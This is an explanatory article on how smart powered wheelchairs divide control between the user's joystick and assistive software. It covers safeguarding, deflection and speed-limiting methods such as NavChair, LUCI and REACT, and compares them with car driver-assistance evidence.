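# How smart wheelchairs divide control between the user and the software

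## What a shared-control wheelchair is

A powered wheelchair has a battery, electric motors and an input device, usually a joystick, that the user steers with. A smart wheelchair adds sensors and a computer, and its software can change how the chair responds to the joystick. The chair may slow before a wall that the user has not noticed, or straighten a crooked approach to a door. Engineers also call these machines intelligent, robotic or semi-autonomous wheelchairs. In shared control, the user's commands and the software both affect the chair's motion. Arbitration is the rule that sets how much influence each has at a given moment.

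Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoNav Chair*, date the first research projects to the 1990s. Very little of that work has reached its intended users. Loke, Goh and colleagues, in *A Minimal, Deterministic Approach to Shared Control for Safe Powered Wheelchair Driving*, count two commercial products that assist driving without alterations to the building: the Smile Smart System and LUCI, an accessory that adds sensors and a computer to an existing chair. Only LUCI handles kerbs and drop-offs as well as walls, doors and people.

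### From the joystick to the wheels

An ordinary powered chair needs only two electronic units. PG Drives Technology's *R-net Technical Manual* (2015), which covers a control system found on several manufacturers' chairs, calls them the joystick module and the power module. The joystick module reads the stick's position, and the power module supplies power to the motors. The further the user pushes the stick from its centre, the faster the chair moves. When the user lets go, the brakes come on automatically. Buttons beside the stick raise or lower the maximum speed.

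A command is a pair of numbers, (v, ω), where v is the forward speed in metres per second and ω is the turning rate in radians per second, positive to the left. Pushing the stick forward sets v and pushing it sideways sets ω. Many of these chairs turn by running one drive wheel faster than the other. If the wheels are a distance b apart, the right wheel must roll at v + ωb/2 and the left at v − ωb/2. If both numbers in the command stay constant, the chair follows a circle of radius v/|ω|.

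The wheelchair Carlson and Demiris used for their experiments in *Collaborative Control for a Robotic Wheelchair* had a top speed of 1 m/s and a maximum turning rate of π/2 rad/s, or a quarter turn each second. At full speed and full turn, it would trace a circle about 0.64 m in radius. It took around two seconds to reach top speed from a standstill, so its motion always lagged somewhat behind the command.

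A smart wheelchair usually puts its computer between the two modules. The NavChair prototype, described in *NavChair* (Simpson, Levine and colleagues, 1998), already worked this way. Its computer interrupted the joystick's signal, combined it with sonar readings and sent a new signal to the power module. In *Modular and Adaptive Wheelchair Automation*, Argall proposed an add-on kit for the same position, with a basic parts list of $670, and noted that several makers design their electronics to accept signals from add-on controllers. Connecting through those electronics should leave the warranty intact.

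*ChairNav* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts an adapter on the cable between the R-net joystick and the motor controller of a Permobil chair. The adapter rewrites the joystick's messages as they pass and leaves the factory electronics and their programming unchanged. Xu and colleagues instead used a circuit board that produces two voltages, one for forward speed and one for rotation, and feeds them into a socket that the manufacturer provides for alternative controls.

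In all these designs, the power module receives commands in the form it expects, whether they come from the user or the software, and the manufacturer's electrical protections keep working. But the power module has no information about the wheelchair's surroundings or the user's intentions, so it will carry out a mistaken command from the software just as it would a correct one from the user. Protection against a wrong guess therefore has to come before the command reaches the power module, either from the arbitration or from the user's ability to override it.

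Designers can choose even what happens when the user lets go of the joystick, the oldest safeguard. In *SWADAPT1*, Leblong, Fraudet and colleagues (2021) tested an assistance module that keeps the usual behavior, stopping the chair as soon as the user releases the joystick. Argall implemented two versions. In one, a zero command from the user stops the chair. In the other, it hands the driving to the software, which makes sense for someone who tires quickly, but the chair may keep moving when a user lets go in alarm.

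### Sensors, map, planner and goal

Range sensors measure the distance from the chair to nearby surfaces. Sonar times the echo of a sound pulse, lidar times reflected laser light, and depth cameras give a distance for each point in an image. Loke and colleagues' LUCI chair combines radar, ultrasonic sensors and depth cameras because each type misses things that another detects.

An obstacle map combines the sensor readings into a picture of the space around the chair. NavChair's map was a grid of small blocks. Each block stored the number of times a reading had placed an object there, so a single false echo had little effect.

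The planner is the software that computes a safe motion from the sensor readings and, in some systems, a goal. A goal is a place the chair should reach, often with a direction to face on arrival. Carlson and Demiris entered their goals by hand as a list of positions, which could include doorways to drive through and desks to approach. On Xu and colleagues' chair, the user picks a destination on a stored map and can then adjust the route with the joystick.

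Many chairs lack one or more of these parts. Huang and colleagues' system steers along pavements using a camera image, without a map prepared in advance. LUCI has no goal. It lowers the maximum speed it allows in any direction where its sensors detect an obstacle or a drop. Without a goal, the software avoids misjudging where the user wants to go, but it cannot line the chair up with a doorway. It can also hinder a user who wants to work at a desk, because its collision detection treats the desk as an obstacle.

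### Who these chairs are for

People whom clinicians hesitate to put in a powered chair have the most to gain from shared control. Loke and colleagues list visual, motor and cognitive impairments among the reasons a person may be unable to drive one safely, and Leblong and colleagues add uncontrolled movements and severe spasticity. For older adults the obstacle is often cognitive. How, Wang and Mihailidis (2013) explain in *Evaluation of an intelligent wheelchair system for older adults with cognitive impairments* that safety worries may keep someone with such an impairment from being allowed a powered chair. Argall cites an older estimate that 1.4 to 2.1 million people would benefit from a smart wheelchair at least some of the time.

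Other users know where they want to go and can judge a gap, but cannot work a joystick. Some of them drive with a head array, a headrest with switches or proximity sensors that respond to head movements. Others use a sip-and-puff switch, a straw into which the user blows or sucks. A joystick gives proportional control, meaning that a bigger push produces a bigger response. Sip-and-puff control is non-proportional. In Loke and colleagues' set-up, it offers four fixed commands, and many users drive with a latch, which keeps the chair rolling while they use their breaths to steer.

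Two of the four drivers in that study had complete spinal cord injuries at the fourth neck vertebra. The man who drove by sip-and-puff reported trouble driving in crowds and in reverse, as well as problems with the straw's position and a blocked filter. The other used a head array and reported mental fatigue from watching for people and objects, and worry about hurting someone. Argall expects software to make more difference with devices like these than with joysticks, because they are harder to drive with. That seems right, but four fixed commands also give the software much less information for working out where the user is heading.

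In *Powered mobility device use in residential aged care*, Dickson, Gohil and Unsworth (2023) reviewed records from 2018 at 33 Australian aged-care homes. They found 55 incidents involving powered mobility devices among 30 residents, and 32 of the incidents were collisions. Most injuries were minor, typically torn skin from a table, bed, wall or door. Five incidents involved physical impact to another person.

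These figures cover mobility scooters as well as powered wheelchairs, and for half the residents the records did not make clear which device was involved. Collision-avoidance software could not have prevented every incident. The two most serious injuries, both suspected fractures, happened while residents were moving themselves into or out of the seat of a stationary device. And 53% of the residents had no recorded training, so a few lessons might have prevented some of the collisions more cheaply than a computer would. Besides injury, drivers risk losing their device. Dickson and colleagues note that staff commonly respond to an incident by taking it away.

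### The families of arbitration

Designers have come up with a good many ways to divide control. Most belong to one of these families, or combine several:

- Safeguarding leaves the user in control, except that the software stops, slows or deflects a command that would cause a collision.
- Modes are named settings, such as door passage, each with its own division of control. Either the user or the software switches between them.
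- Averaging, or linear blending, sends the motors a weighted average of the user's command and the planner's. The planner's share, α, runs from 0 (user alone) to 1 (planner alone).
- Joint probability, or probabilistic shared control, picks the planner's motion that is jointly most probable given the user's likely intention and the safety of each motion.
- Inferred goals come from intent inference: the software estimates the user's goal from the joystick, the chair's motion and the surroundings, then helps the user towards it.
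- Adaptive rules give more or less help according to how well the user is driving.
- Learned rules draw on recorded driving. Huang and colleagues, for example, retrained their software on 1,117 occasions when the user took over from it.

The families overlap. Argall's chair belongs to three of them because it infers which of several doors the user wants, blends the user's command with a planner's, and then checks the result for collisions. Intent inference can't divide control by itself, because it supplies only a goal and a separate rule must determine how strongly the chair steers towards it.

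### The doorway and the desk

Doorways are a good place to compare these rules because drivers have so much trouble with them. Gillham, Pepper and colleagues (2018), in *Feature determination from powered wheelchair user joystick input characteristics*, asked eleven users to note their collisions on a good day and on a bad one. Accidental knocks against door frames were common even on good days. On bad days, users had to back off and line up with a door frame again twice as often, and two of the eleven could not drive at all. Drivers also have little room for error. In Leblong and colleagues' trial, the chair was 62 cm wide and the narrowest passage on the hardest circuit was 75 cm, which left 6.5 cm on each side.

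Suppose a wheelchair is 1 m from a doorway straight ahead, and a desk is 1 m to the right of the doorway. The desk is then √2 m (about 1.41 m) from the wheelchair, 45 degrees to the right. The software predicts that the user is heading for the doorway, but the user wants to go to the desk.

The mistake is reasonable because the doorway is nearer and the chair already points at it, and Carlson and Demiris's software uses distance and heading to calculate its confidence in each possible goal. The user's driving may not correct the error quickly. This example treats the chair and both goals as points, ignores the time needed to pick up speed, and has the chair move at 0.5 m/s. The command for the doorway is (0.5, 0). One command that reaches the desk is (0.5, −0.5), which takes the chair round a quarter circle of radius 1 m. After one second on that curve, the chair has turned about 29 degrees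 but is only 12 cm from the straight line to the doorway. At that point, its position is almost useless for working out where the user is going, and the stick and the heading are much more useful.

The user could also turn 45 degrees on the spot and drive straight to the desk. This may be the only way to get there with a sip-and-puff switch and no latch. However, a user who is lining up with the door could make the same first turn.

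The chair can safely approach either destination with care, so avoiding a crash doesn't determine which way it should go. This case will test each arbitration rule by showing where the chair ends up when the software is wrong about the goal and the user is still steering for the desk, and what the user must do to reach it.

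## Whether the software should guard or drive: wheelchairs and cars

Before choosing an arbitration rule, a designer must decide whether the user should normally drive, with the software stepping in to prevent danger, or the software should drive while the user supervises. Carmakers have faced the same choice, and police crash reports now show the results of some of their decisions.

### Guardian and chauffeur

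Toyota Research Institute's *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2017 CES* (2017), a talk by the institute's head, provides two useful names, Guardian and Chauffeur. Guardian leaves the driver in control except when it detects or anticipates an incident, and then it makes a brief correction. Chauffeur drives for an entire autonomous trip. Pratt said both use basically the same perception and planning software. They differ in when that software acts on the vehicle.

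A guardian can intervene gradually. In Toyota Research Institute's *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2019 CES* (2019), Pratt described "blended envelope control", where the envelope is the set of motions that are safe at that moment. Well inside it, the driver feels fully in control, and near its edge the software starts nudging the car back. Pratt took the idea from fighter jets, whose flight computers translate the pilot's stick movements into commands that keep the aircraft stable. Toyota considers this much harder in a car, where the envelope depends on the car's own physics and on everything the car perceives and predicts around it. In a wheelchair at walking pace, the physics is easier to handle than the perception and prediction.

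SAE International, which sets engineering standards, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Mueller explains in *Advanced driver assistance* that software counts as automation only if it does part of the driving for a sustained period. Emergency braking does not count because it lasts only a moment and then returns control to the driver. Level 1 software gives sustained help with either speed or steering. Level 5 software, which does not yet exist, would be able to drive anywhere.

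| Feature | What the software does | What the person must do | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | Brakes if a crash is close and the driver has not reacted | Drive | 0 |
| Lane keeping assistance | Steers or brakes lightly when the car drifts out of its lane | Drive | 0 |
| Supervised self-driving | Controls steering and speed continuously | Watch the road and take over at any moment | 2 |
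| Conditional automation | Does all the driving in certain conditions | Take over on request | 3 |
| Robotaxi | Does all the driving in certain places | Nothing | 4 |

Pratt named emergency braking as an early form of Guardian. A robotaxi is a Chauffeur. Supervised self-driving (Level 2) is harder to classify. Pratt counted Levels 2 to 5 as Chauffeur in his 2017 talk but only Levels 4 and 5 in 2019. In practice, Level 2 reverses the roles in Guardian, because the software does the routine driving and the human has to spot danger and step in.

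A higher SAE level means less work for the driver, but not necessarily more safety. For this reason, Toyota researcher Eustice told Mobility Engineering that Guardian "doesn't really map onto the SAE definition" (*As Early Autonomy Questions Roil the Industry, Toyota Hews to Driver-Enhancement Philosophy*).

### The record of guarding in cars

The best evidence concerns emergency braking. PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, matches police crash reports with records of the features each car had when it left the factory. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) used data on 98 million vehicles and crash reports from 16 states. Automatic emergency braking made cars 49.1% less likely to run into the back of another. It cut such crashes involving a moderate or worse injury by 55.3%. Newer generations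 of the technology cut rear-end crashes of any severity by 53%, compared with 44% for older ones. A separate calculation based on the mileage of individual vehicles gave 50%, according to NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*.

Steering assistance has achieved much less. PARTS found that lane keeping assistance combined with a warning reduced crashes in which a single vehicle left the road by 5.3%, while the warning alone made no significant difference. NHTSA estimated that lane keeping assistance reduced fatal crashes of this kind by 24%, but with a wide 95% confidence interval of 2% to 42%. Mueller cites a study in which a forward-collision warning alone prevented 27% of rear-end crashes and a warning with automatic braking prevented about half, which is evidence against a wheelchair that only warns its user.

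The PARTS data also include wheelchair users hit by cars, grouped with pedestrians and cyclists. Emergency braking designed to detect pedestrians cut frontal crashes with this whole group by only 8.5%.

The PARTS data showed which features a car had but not whether they were on at the time of the crash. Mueller reports a survey of more than 2,000 cars arriving at dealerships in 2023, which suggests that emergency braking usually was, since it was on in 93% of them. Among cars that warned of lane departure but did not steer or brake to correct it, only 57% had the warning on. Drivers may turn off features that annoy them, and wheelchair users have more reason than most to do the same if their chair brakes at every table.

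A feature can also work badly for some drivers even if it works well on average. In PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), cars with emergency braking made up a larger-than-average share of rear-end crashes involving older drivers, curved roads or wintry surfaces. These figures only describe who crashed, and PARTS did not measure how well the brakes worked for each group. But many potential smart wheelchair users are old, so a designer would want separate results for them.

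### The record of supervising in cars

Supervised self-driving has no comparable safety record. Mueller reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), where she works, found that Level 2 cars crashed no less often than cars from the same makers that had only crash-avoidance features.

IIHS had earlier found that Nissan Rogues with the ProPILOT Assist system had 62% fewer front-to-rear crashes than vehicles with no crash-avoidance features, but something else about those cars or their owners, possibly better headlights, was probably responsible. The difference was just as large on slow roads, where the system offers little help.

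Drivers supervising a car's software in heavy traffic have to intervene often. For *2025 Active Driving Assistance Systems* (2025), the American motoring organisation AAA tested five Level 2 cars in congestion around Los Angeles, over an average of 342 miles each. A notable event occurred every 3.2 miles on average, most often a poor response to another car cutting in, and the driver intervened in 85% of the 533 events. Cars that allowed hands-free driving had an event every 7.2 miles, compared with every 2.3 miles for the others. In his 2017 talk, however, Pratt worried that rarer handovers might make drivers trust a system too much.

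In *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the NTSB, the American accident investigation board, concluded that over-reliance on automation contributed to two fatal crashes in 2024. In both, a Ford in hands-free BlueCruise mode hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, and neither the driver nor the car braked or steered. One driver was occupied with the car's touchscreen. The other was impaired and probably using a phone. The board found that a brief glance at the road was enough to reset the timer for the distraction alert. It also judged that the cars were probably going too fast, and the roads were too dark, for the collision-avoidance systems to prevent either crash.

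Even without an emergency, people vary widely in how long they need to take over. EE World Online describes a simulator experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which 26 drivers at 70 mph needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At that speed, a car covers about 60 m in the shorter time and 800 m in the longer. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis of 129 studies, found that people respond faster when the situation is urgent, when they are not holding a device and when the alert uses sound or vibration. It found no consistent effect of age.

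Letting people share the steering seems to help keep them engaged. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) found that drivers used to systems that switch off when the driver steers were less willing to put their hands on the wheel in tricky situations than drivers whose systems allow some manual steering.

Software that drives without a supervisor has done far better. In an IIHS comparison that Mueller summarises, Waymo's driverless taxis had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities and years. These taxis are Level 4 vehicles, which drive only in areas and conditions that the company has prepared for. In cars, then, the case is strong for software that guards a human driver and for software that drives alone in a limited area, but weak for software that drives and relies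 on a person to watch it.

### What changes in a wheelchair

Indoors, a vehicle's low speed often gives its supervisor no extra time, because the distances are shorter too. In the doorway-and-desk case, if the software drives at 0.5 m/s towards the doorway 1 m ahead, the chair arrives in two seconds. If the user reacted as fast as the quickest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator, the chair would already have travelled 95 cm. With the slowest driver's reaction time, it would have travelled nearly 13 m, assuming nothing got in its way. Car drivers with no reason to hurry are only a rough guide to wheelchair users, but two seconds is not long for anyone who steers by breath. Nobody gets hurt in this example, but the user has to back out of the doorway and start again, which is a nuisance for most people and difficult for someone who struggles to drive in reverse.

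With a guardian, the same wrong guess about the goal does no harm on the way to the desk, because the user steers throughout, but it can cause trouble in the last few centimetres. Designers of emergency braking for cars can safely assume that no driver wants to touch the vehicle in front, but a wheelchair user wants to get their knees under the desk, pull up beside the bed and reach the lift button. The same distance-sensor reading can mean an accident in a corridor or an arrival at a desk, so even a guardian has to estimate what the user is trying to do.

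A car can get much of that information from lanes. Painted lines show where the driver probably means to go, and using the turn signal before crossing one stops the lane system from treating the move as a mistake. The floor between the wheelchair and the desk has no lines, and nobody signals a turn towards a desk. Racing drivers don't keep to lanes either. *Dreaming to Assist* (DeCastro, Silva and colleagues, 2024), which used only simulated drivers, trained a "racing guardian" to keep a car on the track and out of collisions. It found that the guardian also had to infer whether the driver meant to pass an opponent or stay behind.

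The user's abilities matter even more. Level 2 automation relies on a driver who can notice a mistake, decide what to do and do it within a second or two. Some of the people who would gain most from a smart wheelchair can't do all of this. If a chair drives them, its software has to handle its own failures, as a robotaxi's does. A guardian may not help them either, because they would still have to drive. People who can't drive a car can still take a taxi, but those who can't drive a powered wheelchair usually have to wait for someone to push them. A chauffeur could spare them that wait. Crash statistics don't measure this benefit, which for some users could outweigh a modest number of bumps.

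Self-driving cars need a safe fallback for when they can't keep driving. Mueller notes that states which allow cars without a licensed driver on board generally require them to be able to stop on the shoulder or reach some other "minimal risk condition". Stopping in place is usually safe enough for a wheelchair indoors, but not on a road crossing. A chair moving at 1 m/s takes seven seconds to cross a 7 m road, and a false alarm halfway leaves its user sitting in traffic. All three people who died in the two BlueCruise crashes were drivers of stationary vehicles, and judging by PARTS's figures, emergency braking in approaching cars offers little protection to someone in a wheelchair. The safe place is usually the far kerb, so a guardian that can only stop the chair is incomplete outdoors unless the user can override it quickly.

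### Chairs on sale and on show

LUCI is a guardian, since it limits the chair's speed but has no goal. Several newer machines offer to drive as well.

The software in the Strutt ev1c can drive or guard, depending on where the chair is. TechRadar's *I rode in a self-driving powered wheelchair that avoids obstacles and people* describes a ride at the IFA trade fair in Berlin in September 2026. The chair maps a home with cameras and lidar, much as a robot vacuum cleaner does, and can then drive itself from room to room. Outside the places it has mapped, the user drives and the software adds automatic safety measures. The evidence from cars suggests that this division is sensible, because the software drives only in a small, known area and guards on the street. One journalist's ride shows that the functions exist, but not how often they fail. Strutt (2026) used the same fair to enter the European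 market and introduce a second version, the ev1e.

Xcanbot, which also makes robot lawnmowers, showed a "seated mobility robot" called the Mate X at IFA Berlin. According to the company's *XcanMow Mix 2000 Robot Mower Makes Its European Debut at IFA Berlin* (2026), the chair drives itself to a chosen destination while monitoring 180 degrees ahead. The company's description includes no test results and doesn't specify what the chair can detect while backing away from a desk.

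In China, *能自动刹停还带按摩的轮椅* (2026), a video from 贝壳财经视频, the business channel of *The Beijing News*, showed a reporter trying a machine that looks like a powered wheelchair and has a car-style driving system, automatic braking and a massage function. This was also a demonstration, not a trial.

Smart wheelchairs are often compared to cars. TechRadar likens the ev1c to Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system whose driver must keep watching the road. The comparison fits a ride in which the user watches and can intervene, but not the ev1c's advertised ability to come when its owner summons it, because then nobody is in the seat to supervise.

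An "L2" label on a wheelchair has the same weakness. SAE wrote its levels for road vehicles, and Level 2 describes how the driver and the software divide the work. It sets no minimum standard for avoiding collisions. Taken literally, the label means that the user must catch the software's mistakes. A clinician assessing the chair would need to know whether this particular user can do that, and what the chair does if they don't.

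## Stopping, slowing or deflecting the joystick command

Safeguarding software can respond in three ways to a command that would cause a collision. A veto stops the chair or blocks movement in one direction. A speed limit lets the chair go where the user points it, but more slowly as an obstacle gets closer. A deflection turns the chair towards a nearby direction that is safe. Many chairs combine these. The software can do all three without knowing the user's destination, but any of them can keep the user from getting close to a desk they want to reach.

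### Blocking a direction

The University of Toronto's anti-collision system, designed for older adults with cognitive impairments such as dementia, blocks joystick commands that would move the chair towards a nearby obstacle. How and colleagues mounted a stereo camera, which measures depth, on the front of a powered chair. The software detects any object closer than 700 mm and above a minimum size, and works out whether it is to the left, in the middle or to the right. A circuit between the joystick and the motor controller then blocks movement in that direction: forward-left, forward or forward-right. The other movements still work, so a walking frame on the right doesn't prevent a left turn. The block ends when that area is clear.

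If an obstacle has held the chair still for about two seconds, the software compares the free space on each side and plays a prompt such as "try turning left". It repeats the prompt every five seconds until the chair moves. How and colleagues wanted the system to support the driver's abilities without replacing them, and to leave room for exploring and learning. This leaves much of the work to the user, and the two people who completed the trial followed only some of the prompts. Mihailidis, one of the researchers, also told HME News about an add-on from the Toronto company Braze Mobility that gives audio prompts when the driver is about to hit something.

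A veto suits people who may not notice an obstacle, because a chair that stops is easy to understand, but it is less suitable for people who find it hard to get moving again. For example, a sip-and-puff driver who stops against a door frame has to get away from it using four fixed commands.

### Slowing down near obstacles

LUCI, the commercial add-on, divides the space around the chair into eight zones. Loke and colleagues explain that each zone has two limits, one for forward or backward speed and one for turning. LUCI recalculates all 16 limits ten times a second, and a command below them passes through unchanged. At 1 m/s a chair travels 10 cm between updates, so the limits must leave a margin of at least that distance.

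NavChair's speed limit depends on the square root of the distance to the nearest obstacle in the chair's path. This matches the physics of braking, since a chair that slows at a constant rate a can stop within a distance d from any speed up to √(2ad). If a is 0.5 m/s², the limit is 1 m/s when the chair has 1 m left before its stopping point, 0.5 m/s at 25 cm and 0.2 m/s at 4 cm. The user feels steady braking instead of a jolt. Simpson and colleagues also had the software project the path using the chair's exact rectangular outline, which let the chair get closer to objects safely.

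Speed limits work well for someone who steers accurately but misjudges gaps or drives through them too fast. The chair keeps to the direction the user chose, so its path stays predictable. But a chair heading for a door frame will still reach it or stop just short, and the user will have to line up again.

### NavChair's parabola

Deflection can spare the user that second attempt. NavChair's developers began with the Vector Field Histogram, a method from mobile robotics. It finds the directions in which the density of obstacles is below a fixed threshold and picks the one closest to the joystick's. Robots using it can weave through clutter with little loss of speed, but Levine, Bell and Koren reported in an earlier paper on NavChair that a person in the seat experiences this weaving as sudden, unpredictable turns. The method's influence over the chair was also fixed, so it couldn't give the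 user more control in some situations than in others.

Its replacement, the Minimum Vector Field Histogram, has four steps:

1. Sonar readings update the obstacle grid around the chair.
2. The software converts the grid into a polar histogram, which gives an obstacle density h(θ) for each direction θ. The density depends on how close an obstacle is and how certain the software is that it exists.
3. The software adds a parabola centred on the joystick direction j, and chooses the direction with the lowest total, h(θ) + k(θ − j)².
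4. It reduces the speed according to the distance to the nearest obstacle in the path.

The constant k sets the steepness of the parabola, and so the penalty for departing from the user's direction. Suppose the joystick points straight ahead, at 0 degrees, and the software is comparing three directions:

| Direction | Obstacle density | Total if k = 0.005 | Total if k = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 10 | 10 + 0 = 10 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
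| 20° | 4 | 4 + 2 = 6 | 4 + 8 = 12 |
| 40° | 1 | 1 + 8 = 9 | 1 + 32 = 33 |

The chair turns 20 degrees with the wide, shallow parabola (k = 0.005) and goes straight with the narrow, steep one (k = 0.02). The choice changes at k = 0.015, where the two directions have equal totals. Below k = 0.0025, the penalty is so small that the chair turns the full 40 degrees. The width of the parabola therefore sets how much authority the software has over the direction. NavChair used this to create some of its modes, with a wide parabola for general driving and a narrow one for doorways.

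Of the three parabolas, the steep one sends the chair towards the densest obstacles. The older method would have chosen only a direction below its threshold. The new one may choose a direction above it, so it relies on the speed limit to prevent a collision. This trade is reasonable because it lets the user drive close to a door post on purpose. Levine, Bell and Koren tried each method ten times at a range of door widths from 0.65 to 1.2 m, and the new one got the chair through more often and tended to centre it in the opening.

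They also tested both methods in a U-shaped hallway 30 m long. A blindfolded driver using the new method averaged 0.77 m/s and 0.78 m/s in two runs, without a collision. An experienced driver with no assistance averaged 1.62 m/s. The new method was about as fast as the old one and gave a smoother ride, but the comparison is rough because each method had only two runs.

### Searching for the nearest safe heading

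Carlson and Demiris considered even this version of NavChair too cautious for their experiments. It needed 18 cm of spare width to get through a gap 70% of the time, and the narrowest door on their route left only 10 cm. Their own method starts from the joystick direction and tests one heading after another:

1. The software predicts the area the chair will sweep through in the next 100 milliseconds and adds a margin that depends on its speed. The area can allow for the user's arms and legs, which often stick out beyond the frame.
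2. It centres this area on the joystick direction and compares its edge with the laser scanner's distance readings, angle by angle. If the edge reaches an obstacle at any angle, the heading is unsafe.
3. It then tries a heading slightly to one side of the joystick direction, then one slightly to the other side, and continues alternating further outwards, up to 45 degrees.
4. It accepts the first safe heading. If this differs significantly from the motion the chair was about to make, the software cuts the forward speed in proportion to the difference and turns the chair.

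In one example from their paper, the user held the joystick straight forward while the chair faced a gap between a door and a small robot. The search moved the heading about 45 degrees to the right, towards the open doorway.

A heading either passes this test or fails it, so the search can't accept a slightly less safe heading that is closer to the one the user wants. In the earlier example, if "safe" meant a density below 5, the chair would turn 20 degrees, and a designer would have to change the definition of safe to let the user go straight. Because the search stops at the first safe heading, the chair may pass an obstacle with only the built-in margin to spare, whereas NavChair's method favours the emptier space further away. If a post stands directly ahead with equal room on both sides, the search always picks the side it tries first, even if the user would prefer the other.

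### Limiting speed and turning together

A team at INSA Rennes, a French engineering school, corrects speed and turning rate in one calculation. *Low complex sensor-based shared control for power wheelchair navigation* (Devigne, Karakkat-Narayanan and colleagues, 2016) presented this method, and *Assistive Robotic Technologies for Next-Generation Smart Wheelchairs* (Morbidi, Devigne and colleagues, 2022) outlines how it works. The software uses distance readings to divide all possible combinations of speed and turning rate (v, ω) into an allowed area and a forbidden one. The user has full control while the command stays in the allowed area, and the software progressively corrects commands that fall outside it. The geometry is simple enough for a cheap onboard computer and works with any kind of range sensor. The team's 2022 chair had 48 small optical sensors around its edge.

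Leblong and colleagues tested a wheelchair with ultrasonic sensors. It stops about 15 cm from an obstacle it meets head-on but steers around one it meets at an angle.

A simplified calculation shows why the two cases differ. A point at the front of the chair, 0.5 m ahead of the drive wheels and midway between them, moves forward at the chair's speed v and sideways at 0.5ω, where ω is the turning rate in rad/s. If a wall is directly ahead, the point approaches it at speed v however fast the chair turns, so only slowing down helps at that instant. If the wall instead runs diagonally, with its nearest part 45 degrees to the right, the point approaches it at (v − 0.5ω)/√2 when the chair turns left. If the user drives straight at 0.25 m/s, adding a left turn of 0.5 rad/s reduces this closing speed to zero, and the front of the chair moves parallel to the wall without losing forward speed.

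The software can also warn the user through the joystick. Morbidi and colleagues describe a joystick that resists being pushed towards an obstacle. This resistance can be used with the automatic correction or instead of it. Without the correction, the user feels the warning but keeps full control of the chair.

According to INSA Rennes' *Smart power wheelchair*, the module plugs into the chair's existing electronics, and the user turns it on from the standard controls. A therapist could fit a single sensor unit to help only with reversing out of lifts, or fit sensors around the whole chair. INSA Rennes describes the system as ready for technology transfer, so a manufacturer would still have to bring it to market.

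### When to add deflection to a speed limit

Loke and colleagues' 2026 study compared speed limits alone with speed limits plus deflection on the same chair. Their program, REACT, runs on top of LUCI and does not change the chair's direction until LUCI would have to slow it substantially. REACT then scores 21 headings within 60 degrees either side of the joystick direction. A heading scores higher if LUCI allows more speed that way and if it is closer to the joystick direction. The chair takes the highest-scoring heading at the user's chosen speed or LUCI's limit for that heading, whichever is lower.

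The published weights let REACT steer the chair well away from the user's heading. On LUCI's scale from 0 to 100, each degree of deflection offsets about 0.7 points of speed limit, so a heading 60 degrees away ranks above the user's own if its speed limit is about 42 points higher. NavChair's penalty grows with the square of the angle, so it is light for small corrections and very heavy for large ones. REACT's penalty grows in proportion to the angle, which discourages large turns less. Loke and colleagues acknowledge that their weights can produce aggressive redirection.

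Whether deflection helps seems to depend on the driver. Of the three people who completed the study's driving sessions, two had fewer safety incidents with REACT than with LUCI alone, including the man who drove by sip-and-puff. The third, who has impaired vision, had more incidents with REACT, and the researchers suspect that frequent redirection disoriented him. He preferred a gentler setting. Three people are too few to settle the question, but the pattern makes sense. Deflection saves effort for someone who finds each correction laborious, but someone who can't easily see where the chair is going may need the chair to keep to the direction they chose.

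### Missed obstacles and false stops

A sensor can miss a real obstacle or report one that isn't there. How and colleagues drove their chair towards a wall, a walking frame, a cane, a standing person and a person stepping into its path, 20 times each. The chair stopped all 100 times, whereas the previous version had missed the wall twice and the cane twice. It never stopped falsely in 20 runs with nothing in the way, but that is too few runs to rule out a false-stop rate of one in seven.

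The conditions were also easy. The chair moved at 0.16 m/s, and at that speed a delay of a tenth of a second adds 1.6 cm to the stopping distance, compared with 10 cm at 1 m/s. The lighting was indoor and fixed, whereas strong daylight can blind a camera. The camera covered only the front, so the chair could still hit things with its sides or back.

Reducing unnecessary reactions to noise often increases missed or late reactions to real obstacles, and vice versa. If the Toronto software ignored larger patches in the image, it would stop less often for visual noise, but it might miss a cane. REACT averages recent speed limits so that one noisy reading doesn't make the chair swerve, but this can delay its response to a real obstacle.

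Even touch sensors can make errors. An earlier Toronto chair had a skirt around its base that stopped the chair on contact. How and colleagues report that the skirt missed objects above it or at its gaps, and that it stopped the chair for bumps in the floor.

Holes and kerbs need separate treatment because the danger is a drop in the surface. The Rennes module that Leblong and colleagues tested covered only obstacles that stick up from the ground. A trial registration, *Evaluation of a Robotic Assistance Module Against Positive and Negative Obstacles* (2022), describes a driving module that is also programmed to detect drop-offs.

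### Parking at the desk

In the doorway-and-desk case, safeguarding software leaves the user's curve towards the desk unchanged until the desk is within sensor range. It then stops, slows or deflects the chair, depending on the method.

The Toronto chair stops when its camera is 70 cm from an obstacle. The camera sits 30 cm behind the front of the footrests, so the footrests stop 40 cm from a desk, too far away for the user's knees to fit under it. At that distance, the camera's view is about 88 cm wide. A wider desk could fill the view and cause the chair to block all three forward movements. Two seconds later, the chair starts prompting the user to turn left or right, which is confusing for a person with dementia who has just driven successfully to the desk. How and colleagues left docking at tables to a future version.

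A chair that deflects commands may steer past the desk instead. If the densities in NavChair's example came from a desk straight ahead, the wide parabola would turn the chair 20 degrees away. The narrow one would keep it pointing at the desk, but the speed limit would stop it at a set distance. The Rennes module would stop about 15 cm short on a straight approach and might steer along the desk on a slanting one. Carlson and Demiris's search would probably let the chair get closest, because it covers only the next 100 milliseconds of travel, which is 5 cm at 0.5 m/s, plus the margin.

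If the user has driven straight towards the desk and is 40 cm away, none of these methods would divert the chair into the doorway. The doorway is then 113 degrees to the left of the chair's heading, well outside the range that either Carlson and Demiris's search or REACT covers.

Sensors mounted low, under the footrests, could cause the opposite problem because they may miss a desktop and detect only the empty space beneath it. The user could then park, but the software wouldn't protect their knees or hands from the desktop's edge.

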